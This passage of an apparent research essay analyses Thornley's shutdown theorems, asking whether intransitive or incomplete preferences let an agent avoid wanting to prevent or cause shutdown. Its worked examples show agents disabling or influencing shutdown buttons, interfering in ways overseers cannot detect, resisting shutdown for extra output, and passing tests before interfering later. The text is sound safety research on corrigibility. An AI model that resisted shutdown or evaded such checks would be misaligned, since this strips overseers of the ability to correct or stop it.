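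An agent that takes its own interference into account could escape the First Theorem by violating IP in step 4. Three things would have to be true of it:

- It is indifferent between Prevent and the clean gamble.
- It prefers the clean gamble to Leave.
- It does not prefer Prevent to Leave.

Someone might be indifferent between stealing $100 and finding $100, and prefer finding $100 to finding $10, but not prefer stealing $100 to finding $10. The theft must then count against the $100 in the last comparison, even though it made no difference in the first.

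The agent's attitude to interference has the same structure. Prevent and the clean gamble offer the same chances of staying on and shutting down, and differ only in whether the agent interfered. If the agent prefers the clean gamble to Leave because of its better odds, but does not prefer Prevent to Leave, the interference has cancelled the advantage of those odds. The agent is then averse to interfering, but the aversion disappears when it compares Prevent directly with the clean gamble. A developer who tested only that comparison would conclude that the agent did not care about interfering.

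How reliably this protects the button depends on how the agent compares Prevent and Leave. If it is indifferent between them, its indifference is intransitive, and nothing in Thornley's framework stops it from choosing Prevent. To avoid Prevent reliably, it must prefer Leave. Its preferences then form a broken chain, in which it prefers the clean gamble to Leave and Leave to Prevent, but is indifferent between the clean gamble and Prevent.

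If an SSB agent is indifferent between twins, hiding the aversion in this way has the strange consequence that two of its scores must be equal. Let t be its score for staying on after interfering against shutting down without having interfered, and let s be its score for staying on without interfering against shutting down after interfering. With f at 0.1, its score for Prevent against the clean gamble is 0.09(t − s). If the agent is indifferent between Prevent and the clean gamble, this score is zero, so s must equal t.

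With g at 0.5, Prevent then scores 0.4t against Leave, so the agent avoids Prevent reliably only if t is negative. A negative t makes sense in the first comparison, where it means the agent would rather shut down without having interfered than stay on by interfering. But in the second comparison, it means the agent would rather shut down after interfering than stay on without having interfered. An agent that disliked interference in any ordinary way would have the opposite preference, so its aversion would also lead it to prefer the clean gamble to Prevent.

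Agents outside SSB theory need not have this odd preference, but they would still need an aversion that appears in only some comparisons. Developers seem to have little reason to aim for that instead of an open aversion to interference, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and needs no intransitivity. Thornley's two worries about training apply to both kinds of aversion.

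### Why a trained aversion may fail

Thornley's first worry is that the aversion may be too narrow. An agent that stops blocking access to the button during training may have learned to avoid only the methods that lowered its reward, rather than interference in general. Thornley's *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* mentions the name "nearest unblocked" for this difficulty.

The concept of interference is complicated. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids being switched off early by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Whether an action counts as resistance therefore depends partly on what people want. Thornley argues that simpler conditions are easier to train, and gives the example of a behavioural version of PP, under which an agent that reliably chooses X over Y and Y over Z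 also reliably chooses X over Z. A general tendency to violate PP might be equally simple. But the violation that protects the button must occur only when an option involves interference, so training it requires the same complicated concept as training an ordinary aversion to interference.

Tests can miss a narrow aversion as well. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test of whether agents comply with a shutdown request once it arrives. The test does not cover attempts to prevent the request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. The paper suggests giving agents some influence over whether and when the request comes, for example by placing the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it.

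The second worry is that the aversion may be too weak. Suppose an agent maximises expected facts, treats any interference with the button as a loss of 10 facts, and can reduce the chance of a press by 0.4 if it interferes. It will interfere if staying on would bring more than 25 extra facts, because 0.4 × 25 = 10. If no training task brings more than 20 extra facts, the agent will leave the button alone throughout training and appear safe, but it will interfere when it meets a task that brings 30. A hidden aversion can fail in the same way, since it too must outweigh what the agent gains from better odds of staying on, and developers cannot test it against every opportunity the agent might later meet.

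The two worries also reinforce each other, because a patient agent may spend resources searching for a method of interference that its training did not cover, or may override its aversion and accept the loss.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if their agents would otherwise cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. This affects how important the aversion is, but it does not make intransitivity more useful. Agents that already respect requests to stop do not need a hidden aversion to interfering, and for agents that do not, the aversion has to work in precisely the cases where Thornley doubts that training would produce one.

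### The Second Theorem

Transitivity has a larger role in the Second Theorem, which concerns whether an agent can avoid having a preference about shutdown in the first place. Suppose that an agent lacks a preference between X and Y. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent. The rest of the proof applies PI and IP to four cases:

- If the agent prefers some option to X, then by PI it also prefers that option to Y.
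- If it prefers some option to Y, then by PI it also prefers that option to X.
- If it prefers X to some option, then by IP it also prefers Y to that option.
- If it prefers Y to some option, then by IP it also prefers X to that option.

The *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* applies this reasoning to a short trajectory, s, and two long ones, l1 and l2, where the agent prefers l2 to l1. The agent cannot be indifferent between s and both long trajectories. If it is indifferent between s and l1, then by PI it prefers l2 to s, so it has a reason to prevent a press whenever pressing would lead to s and not pressing would lead to l2. If it is indifferent between s and l2, then by IP it prefers s to l1, so it may have a reason to cause a press.

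For an agent with complete preferences, PI and IP imply each other. Suppose that PI holds, and that the agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z. To derive IP, we need to show that it prefers X to Z. If it were indifferent between X and Z, then by PI it would prefer Y to X, which contradicts its indifference between them. If it preferred Z to X, then by PI it would prefer Z to Y, which contradicts its preference for Y over Z. By completeness, it must therefore prefer X to Z. A similar argument derives PI from IP.

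So the theorem depends on Completeness and on whether the agent treats options it is indifferent between as interchangeable in strict comparisons. The proof does not use PP. An agent that has a strict cycle among its long trajectories but satisfies PI and IP everywhere still cannot be indifferent between s and each of two long trajectories if it prefers one of the two to the other. An agent that violates PI and IP can be indifferent between s and every long trajectory while preferring some long trajectories to others. This pattern, intransitive indifference, removes the reason the Second Theorem gives for expecting a preference about shutdown.

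### The Third Theorem

The Third Theorem concerns interference that requires the agent to give something up. Thornley writes a trajectory as a list of the agent's success at each timestep. For the fact-finder, ⟨50, shutdown⟩ means it discovers 50 facts at the first timestep and shuts down at the second, while ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ means it discovers nothing at the first timestep, 101 facts at the second, and shuts down at the third.

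In this notation, Thornley's example of 101 facts later against 50 now has three steps:

1. The agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because it is patient.
2. It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because the extra timestep adds nothing.
3. By PI, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

It would therefore give up 50 facts to stay on. A more patient agent, which would trade one fact now for at least 1.1 later, would give up as many as 91 facts to get the same 101.

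This example uses PI because the agent is indifferent in step 2. The general proof compares an ordinary long trajectory with one that is the same up to a point and then ends in shutdown. If the agent is indifferent between them, the proof uses PI to show that the agent would give something up to prevent shutdown in some cases, and IP to show that it would give something up to cause shutdown in others. If the agent prefers one trajectory to the other, the proof uses PP instead.

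Suppose we change the example so that the second timestep would bring 10 facts even if the agent had already discovered 50. The agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 10, shutdown⟩, since it gives up 50 facts now and gains 91 later. It also prefers ⟨50, 10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, since the second timestep adds 10 facts. By PP, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown.

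An agent that violates PP here might refuse to give up 50 facts to delay shutdown. If it has a strict cycle, it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩, so it keeps the facts and accepts the shutdown. If it has a broken chain, it is indifferent between the two and might choose either.

But suppose this agent has already discovered its 50 facts and can influence the button without giving anything up. If the button stays unpressed, it gets ⟨50, 10, shutdown⟩. If someone presses the button, it gets ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It still prefers the first, so by Better Chances it chooses Prevent. Violating PP has changed what the agent will give up to interfere, but it still wants to interfere when it has to give up nothing.

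The agent may also be willing to give up fewer facts to stay on. Despite this violation, it could prefer ⟨49, 10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, in which case it would give up one fact. A useful agent makes many trades between present and future success, and the proof could apply to any of them. The agent would be unwilling to make any such sacrifice only if PP failed in every case where it prefers to stay on and a patient trade would otherwise lead it to make one.

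The Third Theorem also uses Transitivity in a less obvious way. Thornley represents trajectories by their success at each timestep and their time of shutdown, and justifies this by Pareto Indifference, which makes the agent indifferent between trajectories that match in both respects. A transitive agent must then compare matching trajectories in the same way with any third trajectory. An intransitive agent could be indifferent between a trajectory with interference and a matching one without it, yet compare them differently with a third. So the hidden aversion that could block the First Theorem could also block the Third, and the worries about training it would apply there too.

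The table lists each use of Transitivity and the effect of giving it up.

| Theorem | Condition used | Effect of dropping the condition |
|---|---|---|
| First | PI and IP, to connect lotteries that differ only in the button action | None if the agent compares outcomes without regard to that action. Otherwise, the violation protects the button only by acting as a hidden aversion to interfering. |
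| First | II, for a side result about indifference | None, because the theorem does not need the side result. |
| Second | PI and IP, for the whole proof after Completeness rules out gaps | The agent can be indifferent between shutting down and each of several ways of carrying on that it ranks against one another. |
| Third, where the agent prefers staying on or shutting down | PP | The agent may refuse to pay for interference, but it still interferes when doing so is free. |
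| Third, where the agent is indifferent between staying on and shutting down | PI and IP | The agent may refuse to pay for interference, and in that case it has no preference to act on when interference is free. |

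## What strict cycles do to an agent's choices about shutdown

An agent with a strict cycle may prefer staying on in some comparisons and shutting down in others. These opposing preferences don't cancel out, because each situation involves only one of the comparisons. If the cycle includes trajectories of different lengths, the agent may try to prevent shutdown in one situation and cause it in another, instead of leaving its shutdown button alone in both.

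### Cycles that mix long and short trajectories

The following result and its applications to shutdown are original working.

If a strict cycle contains trajectories of different lengths, the agent prefers a longer trajectory to a shorter one at some step in the cycle and a shorter trajectory to a longer one at another.

To prove this, suppose that the agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, which it prefers to X₁. Let L(X) be the length of trajectory X, and take the difference in length between each trajectory and the next:

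L(X₁) − L(X₂), L(X₂) − L(X₃), …, L(Xₙ) − L(X₁)

These differences add up to zero, because each length is added once and subtracted once. The lengths are not all the same, so at least one difference is positive, where the agent prefers the longer trajectory, and at least one is negative, where it prefers the shorter one.

If a button offers the agent such a pair, the First Theorem applies even without Transitivity, so the agent chooses Prevent if it prefers the longer trajectory and Cause if it prefers the shorter one.

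Take a fact-finding agent with these preferences:

- It prefers a long trajectory with 6 facts to a long trajectory with 4.
- It prefers a long trajectory with 4 facts to a short trajectory with 5.
- It prefers a short trajectory with 5 facts to a long trajectory with 6.

Suppose that the agent has found 5 facts and that someone may now press the button. If its prospects are poor, so that it would end up with only 4 facts by staying on, it prefers to stay on. If its prospects are good, so that it would end up with 6, it prefers to shut down. With chances of a press of 0.1 for Prevent, 0.5 for Leave and 0.9 for Cause, the expected number of facts is:

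| Prospects | Prevent | Leave | Cause | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor: 4 facts if it stays on, 5 if it shuts down | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 | Prevent |
| Good: 6 facts if it stays on, 5 if it shuts down | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 | Cause |

The agent interferes whether prospects are good or poor, and each time it chooses the action that yields the fewest facts. If good and poor prospects are equally common, it averages 4.6 facts, whereas an agent that always left the button alone would average 5. The interference could also be hard to notice. People would succeed in pressing the button 10% of the time when prospects are poor and 90% when they are good, which averages to 50%, the same rate as with an agent that never touched the button.

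This perverse pattern arises whenever a useful agent has cyclic preferences over a short trajectory and two long ones, one better than the other. A useful agent prefers the better long trajectory to the worse one, so the cycle closes only if the agent also prefers the worse long trajectory to the short one, and the short one to the better long one.

### The two trajectories must share a history

The result guarantees that the agent has both kinds of preference, but not that a button will ever give it a choice to which they apply. As Thornley points out, the lotteries in the theorems cover whole trajectories, including what the agent has already done. When the agent reaches a shutdown-influencing state, its past is fixed, and pressing the button determines only whether the trajectory ends there or continues. A button can therefore offer a choice between two trajectories only if they are identical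 up to the moment when it might be pressed.

Suppose the long trajectories in a cycle all begin in one laboratory and the short one begins in another. Then no button gives the agent a choice between a long trajectory and the short one. The agent would face that choice only when deciding where to start work, and people might never let it make that decision.

The fact-finder's poor prospects raise the same issue, because an agent that already has 5 facts can end up with 4 only if it can lose facts, for instance when later work refutes an earlier finding. In the notation of the Third Theorem, shutting down gives ⟨5, shutdown⟩, poor prospects give ⟨5, −1, shutdown⟩, and good prospects give ⟨5, 1, shutdown⟩. All three begin with 5, so a button can give the agent a choice between shutting down and either poor or good prospects.

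If facts can only accumulate, the agent still causes shutdown when its prospects are good, but it can no longer prevent shutdown without giving anything up. It may still be able to prevent shutdown by giving up facts. Suppose the agent can work at full speed during the first timestep, find 5 facts and then be shut down. Alternatively, it can spend part of that timestep disabling the shutdown button, find 2 facts, and find 2 more at the second timestep. If it cares only about the total number of facts and the time of shutdown, it is choosing between a short trajectory with 5 facts and a long one with 4. It prefers the long one, so it disables the button even though it finds one fact fewer.

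### When the agent looks further ahead

Cycles also make an agent's behaviour depend heavily on what it expects to do later. Consider an agent that prefers running for two timesteps to running for one, three to two, and one to three. There is a shutdown button after the first timestep and another after the second. For simplicity, suppose that the action Prevent always stops a button from being pressed and Cause always gets it pressed.

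At the second button, the agent chooses between two timesteps and three. It prefers three, so it chooses Prevent. If it foresees this at the first button, it chooses Cause and shuts down immediately, because staying on would lead to three timesteps and it prefers one to three.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know about the second button and expects to run for at most two timesteps. At the first button it prefers two timesteps to one, so it chooses Prevent. When it discovers the second button, it chooses Prevent again and runs for three timesteps, which it likes less than the single timestep it could have had. With the same preferences, an agent that would seek shutdown if it knew about the second button resists shutdown twice when it doesn't.

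### Cycles among trajectories of one length

A cycle that contains only trajectories of the same length affects shutdown much less. In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent shuts down immediately if someone presses the button, so every trajectory in P is shorter than every trajectory in U. The agent's choice therefore never depends directly on a preference between two trajectories of the same length.

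Under SSB utility, the score for U against P depends only on pairs of trajectories with different lengths. A developer could therefore add or remove cycles among trajectories of equal length without changing how the agent treats its shutdown button, as long as U and P stayed the same.

The cycle can still matter indirectly, by changing what the agent expects to do if it stays on. Suppose the agent has a strict cycle among three research plans of equal length, A, B and C, and it prefers A and B to shutting down but prefers shutting down to C. It chooses Prevent if it expects to carry out A or B, and Cause if it expects to carry out C. Predicting how it will treat the button therefore requires knowing which plan it would choose from the three, and its preferences alone don't determine that.

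### Choosing when something better is always available

The theorems assume that an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one. When all the available actions form a strict cycle, this assumption rules out all of them. An agent that kept comparing them and never acted would leave its shutdown button alone, but it would also do no work. An agent that does act violates the assumption, so the theorems no longer predict what it will do.

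If an agent satisfies Better Chances and ignores the button action when comparing outcomes, its preferences over Prevent, Leave and Cause can form a cycle only if these options differ in something besides the chance of a press. They usually differ in other ways, because interfering with the button takes time and resources.

In the following example, with invented numbers, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, interfere with it lightly or interfere with it heavily. More interference makes shutdown less likely but reduces the agent's output.

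| Action | Chance of survival | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 90% | 12 |
| Light interference | 94% | 11 |
| Heavy interference | 98% | 10 |

The agent ignores differences in survival of less than 5 percentage points and goes by output instead. It prefers Leave to light interference, because survival differs by only 4 points and Leave has higher output. It prefers light interference to heavy interference for the same reason. But survival is 8 points higher under heavy interference than under Leave, so the agent prefers heavy interference to Leave. These preferences form a strict cycle, with the same structure as the choices Tversky tried to elicit with his gambles.

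The cycle depends on where the threshold lies. If the agent noticed a difference of 4 points, it would prefer heavy interference to both alternatives. If it ignored differences of 8 points as well, it would prefer Leave to both. An agent that traded survival against output at a fixed rate would never have a cycle. It would choose Leave if it valued a unit of output at more than 4 points of survival, and heavy interference if at less. So an agent can leave this button alone without cyclic preferences if it gives enough weight to its work.

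Manzini and Mariotti (2011), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, study agents that apply criteria in order and ignore small differences on each. They stress that how such an agent chooses between two options does not determine how it chooses from a larger set. The threshold agent could follow any of several rules for larger sets, and it would treat the shutdown button very differently depending on the rule.

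### Comparing the options in sequence

The simplest rule is to compare two options, keep the preferred one, and compare it with the next. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, studies agents that do this by following a fixed list. For the threshold agent, the order of the list decides everything:

| Order of comparison | Preferred in the first comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, light, heavy | Leave | Heavy interference |
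| Light, heavy, Leave | Light interference | Leave |
| Heavy, Leave, light | Heavy interference | Light interference |

Swapping the first two options doesn't change the outcome. The agent always chooses the last option, because it prefers that option to whichever of the first two it kept.

Many decision-makers start from doing nothing and then look for improvements. If the threshold agent did this, it would consider Leave first and never choose it. It would instead choose whichever level of interference, heavy or light, it considered last.

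A developer might try to exploit the rule by making the agent consider Leave last. This works when all three options are available, because light interference beats heavy interference and then loses to Leave. But if people blocked light interference, the agent would compare heavy interference with Leave and choose heavy interference.

### The top cycle

The agent could look at all its pairwise preferences at once rather than rely on an arbitrary order. One option beats another if the agent prefers the first to the second. The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. If one option beats all the others, the top cycle contains only that option.

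This rule can exclude clearly inferior options. Suppose the threshold agent could also make a clumsy attempt to interfere, with a 60% chance of survival and an output of 9. Each of the other three actions would beat this option, so the top cycle would exclude it. But the top cycle would still contain Leave, light interference and heavy interference, so the rule would not determine whether the agent interferes with the button.

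More elaborate rules of this kind also fail to single out one option. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note in *Tournament Solutions* that any rule that uses only the direction of each pairwise preference, and otherwise treats all options alike, must select all three options in a three-way cycle. This is because each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the pattern of preferences doesn't distinguish Leave from the two kinds of interference. For example, counting how many rivals each option beats gives each a score of one.

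### Maximal lotteries

An agent that cannot single out an option can still choose at random, and it prefers some ways of randomising to others. A lottery over the options is maximal if the agent prefers no other lottery to it. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. Both wrote about voting, but Brandl and Brandt observe that a single agent with cyclic preferences could also choose its most-preferred lottery.

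To find the maximal lottery for the cycle, suppose first that only the direction of each preference counts. A pair of options scores 1 if the agent prefers the first to the second and −1 if it prefers the second. Let a, b and c be the chances of choosing Leave, light interference and heavy interference. Under SSB utility, the lottery's scores against each option are:

- Against Leave: c − b, since heavy interference beats Leave and light interference loses to it.
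- Against light interference: a − c.
- Against heavy interference: b − a.

If the agent prefers no option to the lottery, none of these scores can be negative. So c ≥ b, a ≥ c, and b ≥ a, which means all three are equal and the agent chooses each option with probability 1/3. It therefore interferes with probability 2/3. Over five independent choices, the chance that it never interferes is 1 in 243, or about 0.4%.

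The same calculation applies to rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent can exploit a player who favours any one move. Brandt and colleagues explain that a maximal lottery is always an optimal strategy in this kind of game, where two players each name an option and the preferred one wins. The minimax theorem, a general result about such games, guarantees that a maximal lottery exists.

An agent that chooses by maximal lotteries has to randomise whenever every available option loses to another. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) states, in terms of voting, that choosing one option for certain is a maximal lottery only if no other option beats it. The agent can therefore be certain to choose Leave only if it does not prefer heavy interference to Leave, and in that case there is no cycle.

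An agent might arrive at the same odds without calculating them. Brandt and colleagues describe a procedure that repeatedly compares two options, with the winner staying on to face a random challenger. In a three-way cycle, each option is the current winner a third of the time. If an agent kept reconsidering its options this way and acted on its current favourite when time ran out, it too would interfere about two times in three.

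### When some preferences are stronger than others

The odds change if the agent's preferences differ in strength. Let x be its score for Leave against light interference, y its score for light interference against heavy interference, and z its score for heavy interference against Leave. The lottery's scores against the three options are then zc − xb, xa − yc and yb − za. All three are zero when a, b and c are in the proportions y, z and x, so the chance of choosing Leave is:

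y / (x + y + z)

Each option's chance of being chosen depends on how strongly the agent prefers one of the other two options to the other. A developer who tries to protect the button by strengthening the agent's preference for Leave over light interference, which increases x, therefore makes Leave less likely. In Brandl and Brandt's example of a vote on budget proposals, the three majorities in a cycle have margins of 40, 10 and 10, and the best mixture gives the proposals chances of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The threshold agent's cycle has the same form if x is 40 and y and z are 10, so the agent chooses Leave with probability 1/6, light interference with probability 1/6, and heavy interference with probability 2/3.

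Strengthening the preference for Leave over light interference makes light interference a worse choice. But that makes heavy interference, which the agent prefers to Leave, safer to choose, because only light interference beats it. To make Leave more likely, the developer would have to strengthen the preference for light interference over heavy interference. For the agent to choose Leave 99% of the time, that preference would have to be 99 times as strong as the other two combined.

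### What the threshold agent would do

These odds apply if the agent judges a random choice by comparing the options it might select, pair by pair. The threshold agent might instead judge it by the overall chance of survival and the expected output. Choosing each option a third of the time gives a 94% chance of survival and an expected output of 11, the same as light interference, and the agent prefers Leave to that.

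For any mixture, the threshold agent prefers some alternative. If the mixture includes some interference, the agent prefers one with slightly less, since its output rises and its chance of survival hardly changes. If the mixture includes no interference, the agent prefers heavy interference. Brandl and Brandt's guarantee of a best mixture does not apply, because it requires that if an agent prefers each of two options to a third, it also prefers any mixture of those two to the third. The threshold agent prefers both Leave and heavy interference to a mixture with a 93% chance of survival, but it prefers that mixture to a coin toss between Leave and heavy interference.

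Manzini and Mariotti propose a rule that suits this agent better. The agent applies its first criterion to the whole set of options and discards any that score too far below another remaining option. It then applies the next criterion to the rest. On survival, the first criterion here, Leave scores 8 points below heavy interference, so the agent discards it. Light interference scores only 4 points below, so it stays. The agent then compares the two remaining options on output and always chooses light interference.

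If heavy interference had not been an option, the agent would have chosen Leave, because light interference alone improves its survival too little for it to notice. Its preferences still satisfy Option Set Independence, since every pairwise preference is the same in both cases, but adding an option it does not take changes its choice. An agent that had passed every test with light interference available could therefore start using light interference as soon as it discovered a more drastic method.

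## Intransitive indifference as an escape, and how it relates to incomplete preferences

Intransitive indifference escapes the Second Theorem without any strict cycle, and it can do so for every pair of a short and a long trajectory.

### No preference in any of the 36 pairs

Thornley's fact-finder has six short and six long trajectories, which make 36 pairs of one short and one long. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. With intransitive indifference, it can lack a preference in all 36 and still prefer more facts to fewer at each length, keeping all 15 of its preferences among the short trajectories and all 15 among the long ones.

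Of the 220 ways to pick three of the twelve trajectories, 180 include both lengths, and each of these violates Transitivity. For instance, the agent prefers a long trajectory with 5 facts to a long one with 4, but is indifferent between each of them and a short one with 2. The agent has strict preferences only between trajectories of the same length, and there it prefers the one with more facts, so its strict preferences never form a cycle and PP never fails. PI and IP do fail, and the proof of the Second Theorem depends on them.

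Suppose the shutdown button now determines whether the agent gets a short trajectory or a long one. The agent has no preference between the two, so by Better Chances it has none among Prevent, Leave and Cause. It has no reason to interfere or to refrain from interfering, and it may choose Prevent at random. But interference usually takes time or resources, and even a small loss of either might lead the agent to choose Leave. Whether it does depends on how the agent compares lotteries, which its preferences among trajectories do not determine.

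### The same pattern from incomplete preferences

Thornley gets the same pattern by giving up Completeness. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. POST places almost no limits on what the agent wants at a given length. The agent could want more paperclips or more money in its user's bank account, and Thornley argues that people could shut it down in either case. This flexibility should make POST easier to train than full alignment or a general aversion to resisting shutdown.

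Thornley compares these preferences to a choice of ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. But they would choose pistachio over mint with raisins. A POST-agent's lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths is more robust, since it persists however much either trajectory is improved or worsened.

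In behaviour, this is the same as the fact-finder's intransitive indifference. In the work on POST, Thornley defines preference by choice, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The lack of preference counts as indifference only if every improvement or worsening of either option would produce a preference. Otherwise it is a preferential gap.

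On these definitions, all 36 of the fact-finder's pairs are gaps, and intransitive indifference of this kind cannot exist. If an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, then X is an improvement on Y, so by the definition of indifference the agent prefers X to Z. PI is therefore true by definition, and so is IP. But an agent can violate both in the framework of the shutdown theorems, where weak preference is the basic notion.

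The equivalence holds for any set of strict preferences that satisfies PP. If we describe the agent as indifferent between any two different options that these preferences leave unranked, its preferences are complete but may be intransitive. If we instead describe it as having a gap between them, its preferences are transitive but may be incomplete. The strict preferences and the choices are the same under both descriptions. A developer who trains an agent to choose reliably within a length and randomly between lengths therefore does not also have to decide which kind of agent it is.

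### What could tell the two apart

Economists have asked how choices could reveal whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has incomplete preferences over them. Thornley cites a 2006 paper on this by Eliaz and Ok, whose title begins "Indifference or indecisiveness?" We can't use the extra-dollar test to tell the two apart here, because it assumes PI, and whether PI holds is in dispute.

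The reason behind a lack of preference may be more informative. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes two sources. One is limited discernment, where a person doesn't notice differences below some threshold, as with Luce's coffee cups. The other is a conflict between two utility functions that rank the options in opposite ways. If someone with this conflict must choose anyway, they may weigh the two functions differently each time, so their choices vary and look like the errors of a less rational person. Their choices vary most where the two functions conflict most, so patterns in repeated choices could show which source is behind the lack of preference.

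A threshold cannot explain POST, because a large enough improvement would cross it, but a conflict between two utility functions can, as an original example shows. Suppose one function counts the facts an agent finds and adds 10 for every timestep it runs, while the other counts the facts and subtracts 10 for every timestep. The agent prefers one option to another only if both functions score it higher. Between trajectories of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Between trajectories of different lengths whose fact counts differ by at most 5, one function scores the longer trajectory higher and the other scores the shorter one higher, so the agent has no preference.

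This agent may still resist shutdown. Thornley gives an example of an agent that makes paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend some of its resources resisting:

| Action | Shutdown after one timestep | Shutdown after two timesteps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

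If the conflicted agent cares about paperclips instead of facts, the function that rewards running time gives Allow 12.2 and Resist 20.8 on average, while the function that penalises running time gives them −9.8 and −17.2. The two functions rank the options in opposite orders, so the agent has no preference and will sometimes resist. It satisfies POST perfectly, yet losing one paperclip does not deter it from resisting. This result depends on how the agent extends its preferences from trajectories to lotteries, not on whether we call its lack of preference indifference or a gap.

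### How POST is supposed to protect the button

Thornley rules out agents like the conflicted one with a further condition, If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to determine which flavour you get, and you have no preference among the flavours. If the owner offered to bias the wheel for a dollar, you would refuse, because you would be paying to change the odds between things you don't rank. The condition requires an agent to refuse all such offers, including those where the owner would make one of the flavours slightly worse instead of charging a dollar.

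For an agent that has no preference between different lengths, the condition yields a principle that Thornley calls Neutrality. If two lotteries give a positive chance to the same lengths, and one is at least as good as the other at every length and better at some length, the agent reliably chooses the better one. Allow and Resist are such a pair. If shutdown comes after one timestep, Allow gives 1 paperclip and Resist gives none. If it comes after two, Allow gives 3 and Resist gives 2. A neutral agent therefore chooses Allow, whereas an agent that maximised expected paperclips would choose Resist.

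Neutrality applies only if both actions leave every length possible. If an agent thinks Allow makes early shutdown certain and Resist makes it impossible, it is choosing between different lengths and might choose at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never treats a length as impossible. If it gave a length zero probability and updated on its evidence in the standard way, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept bets against that length on any terms.

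Two more assumptions complete the argument. The first, Maximality, is that when choosing from a larger set of options, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another in the set, and chooses at random among the rest. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good at every length and better at some length. Together with Neutrality, these assumptions imply that the agent never resists.

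Thornley discusses cases where resisting is not costly in this sense. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient. This would block shutdown by accident, and installing several buttons could guard against it. A harder case is an agent that treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects 10 paperclips, instead of 2, if it resists and survives to the second timestep. Resisting is now worse for one trajectory length and better for the other, so Neutrality no longer determines whether the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put so little effort into resisting that it would almost certainly fail.

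The description of the agent matters at one point in this argument. The condition about costly shifts matches the parts of one lottery with parts of another, and it treats indifference as good enough for a match. If we describe a POST-agent as indifferent between lengths, the condition contradicts itself, as another original example shows. Suppose three lengths are equally likely:

| Lottery | Short | Medium | Long |
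|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 facts | 0 facts | 0 facts |
| Y | 4 facts | 9 facts | 9 facts |

We can match X's short outcome with Y's short outcome, which is worse. We then match X's medium outcome with Y's long one, and X's long outcome with Y's medium one. The agent is indifferent within the last two pairs, so the condition implies that it prefers X to Y. But we can also match Y's medium outcome with X's medium outcome, which is worse, and pair the remaining outcomes so that their lengths differ. The condition then implies that the agent prefers Y to X.

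If the agent has gaps between lengths, nobody can match outcomes across lengths in this way, so the contradiction disappears. Someone who prefers to speak of intransitive indifference can avoid the contradiction by allowing only matches within a length. Thornley's proof of Neutrality still works under this restriction because it uses only matches of that kind.

### A complete but intransitive version

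With SSB utility, which scores pairs of options, we can build an agent whose preferences are complete from the start. This agent is an original illustration. It scores two trajectories of the same length by the difference in their value, and two trajectories of different lengths at zero. Averaging over pairs drawn independently from two lotteries p and q gives:

φ(p, q) = Σ p_l q_l (E_p[u | l] − E_q[u | l])

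Here p_l and q_l are the probabilities of length l under p and q, E_p[u | l] is the expected value of p if the trajectory has that length, and the sum covers all lengths. Every pair of lotteries has a score, so the agent has no gaps. It is indifferent in all 36 of the fact-finder's pairs.

For Allow against Resist, the calculation is:

0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0) + 0.1 × 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 0.18

The score is positive, so the agent allows shutdown. More generally, if one lottery is at least as good as another at every length and better at some length, no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. The agent therefore satisfies Neutrality without relying on the condition about costly shifts.

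The SSB agent can also do useful work. In an example from Thornley, an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn nothing now but $3 at the next timestep. Under either option, there is a 1% chance that shutdown comes before the next timestep. Neutrality does not decide between the options, because earning now is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late. The SSB agent prefers investing, with a score of 1.96, because late shutdown is far more likely under both options.

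Like Thornley's neutral agents, though, the agent is reckless about getting itself shut down. Suppose it can earn $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 either way. For any given shutdown time, stealing earns $1 more than working, so the agent steals, even though working would earn $100 on average and stealing only $3. Thornley accepts this recklessness because people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

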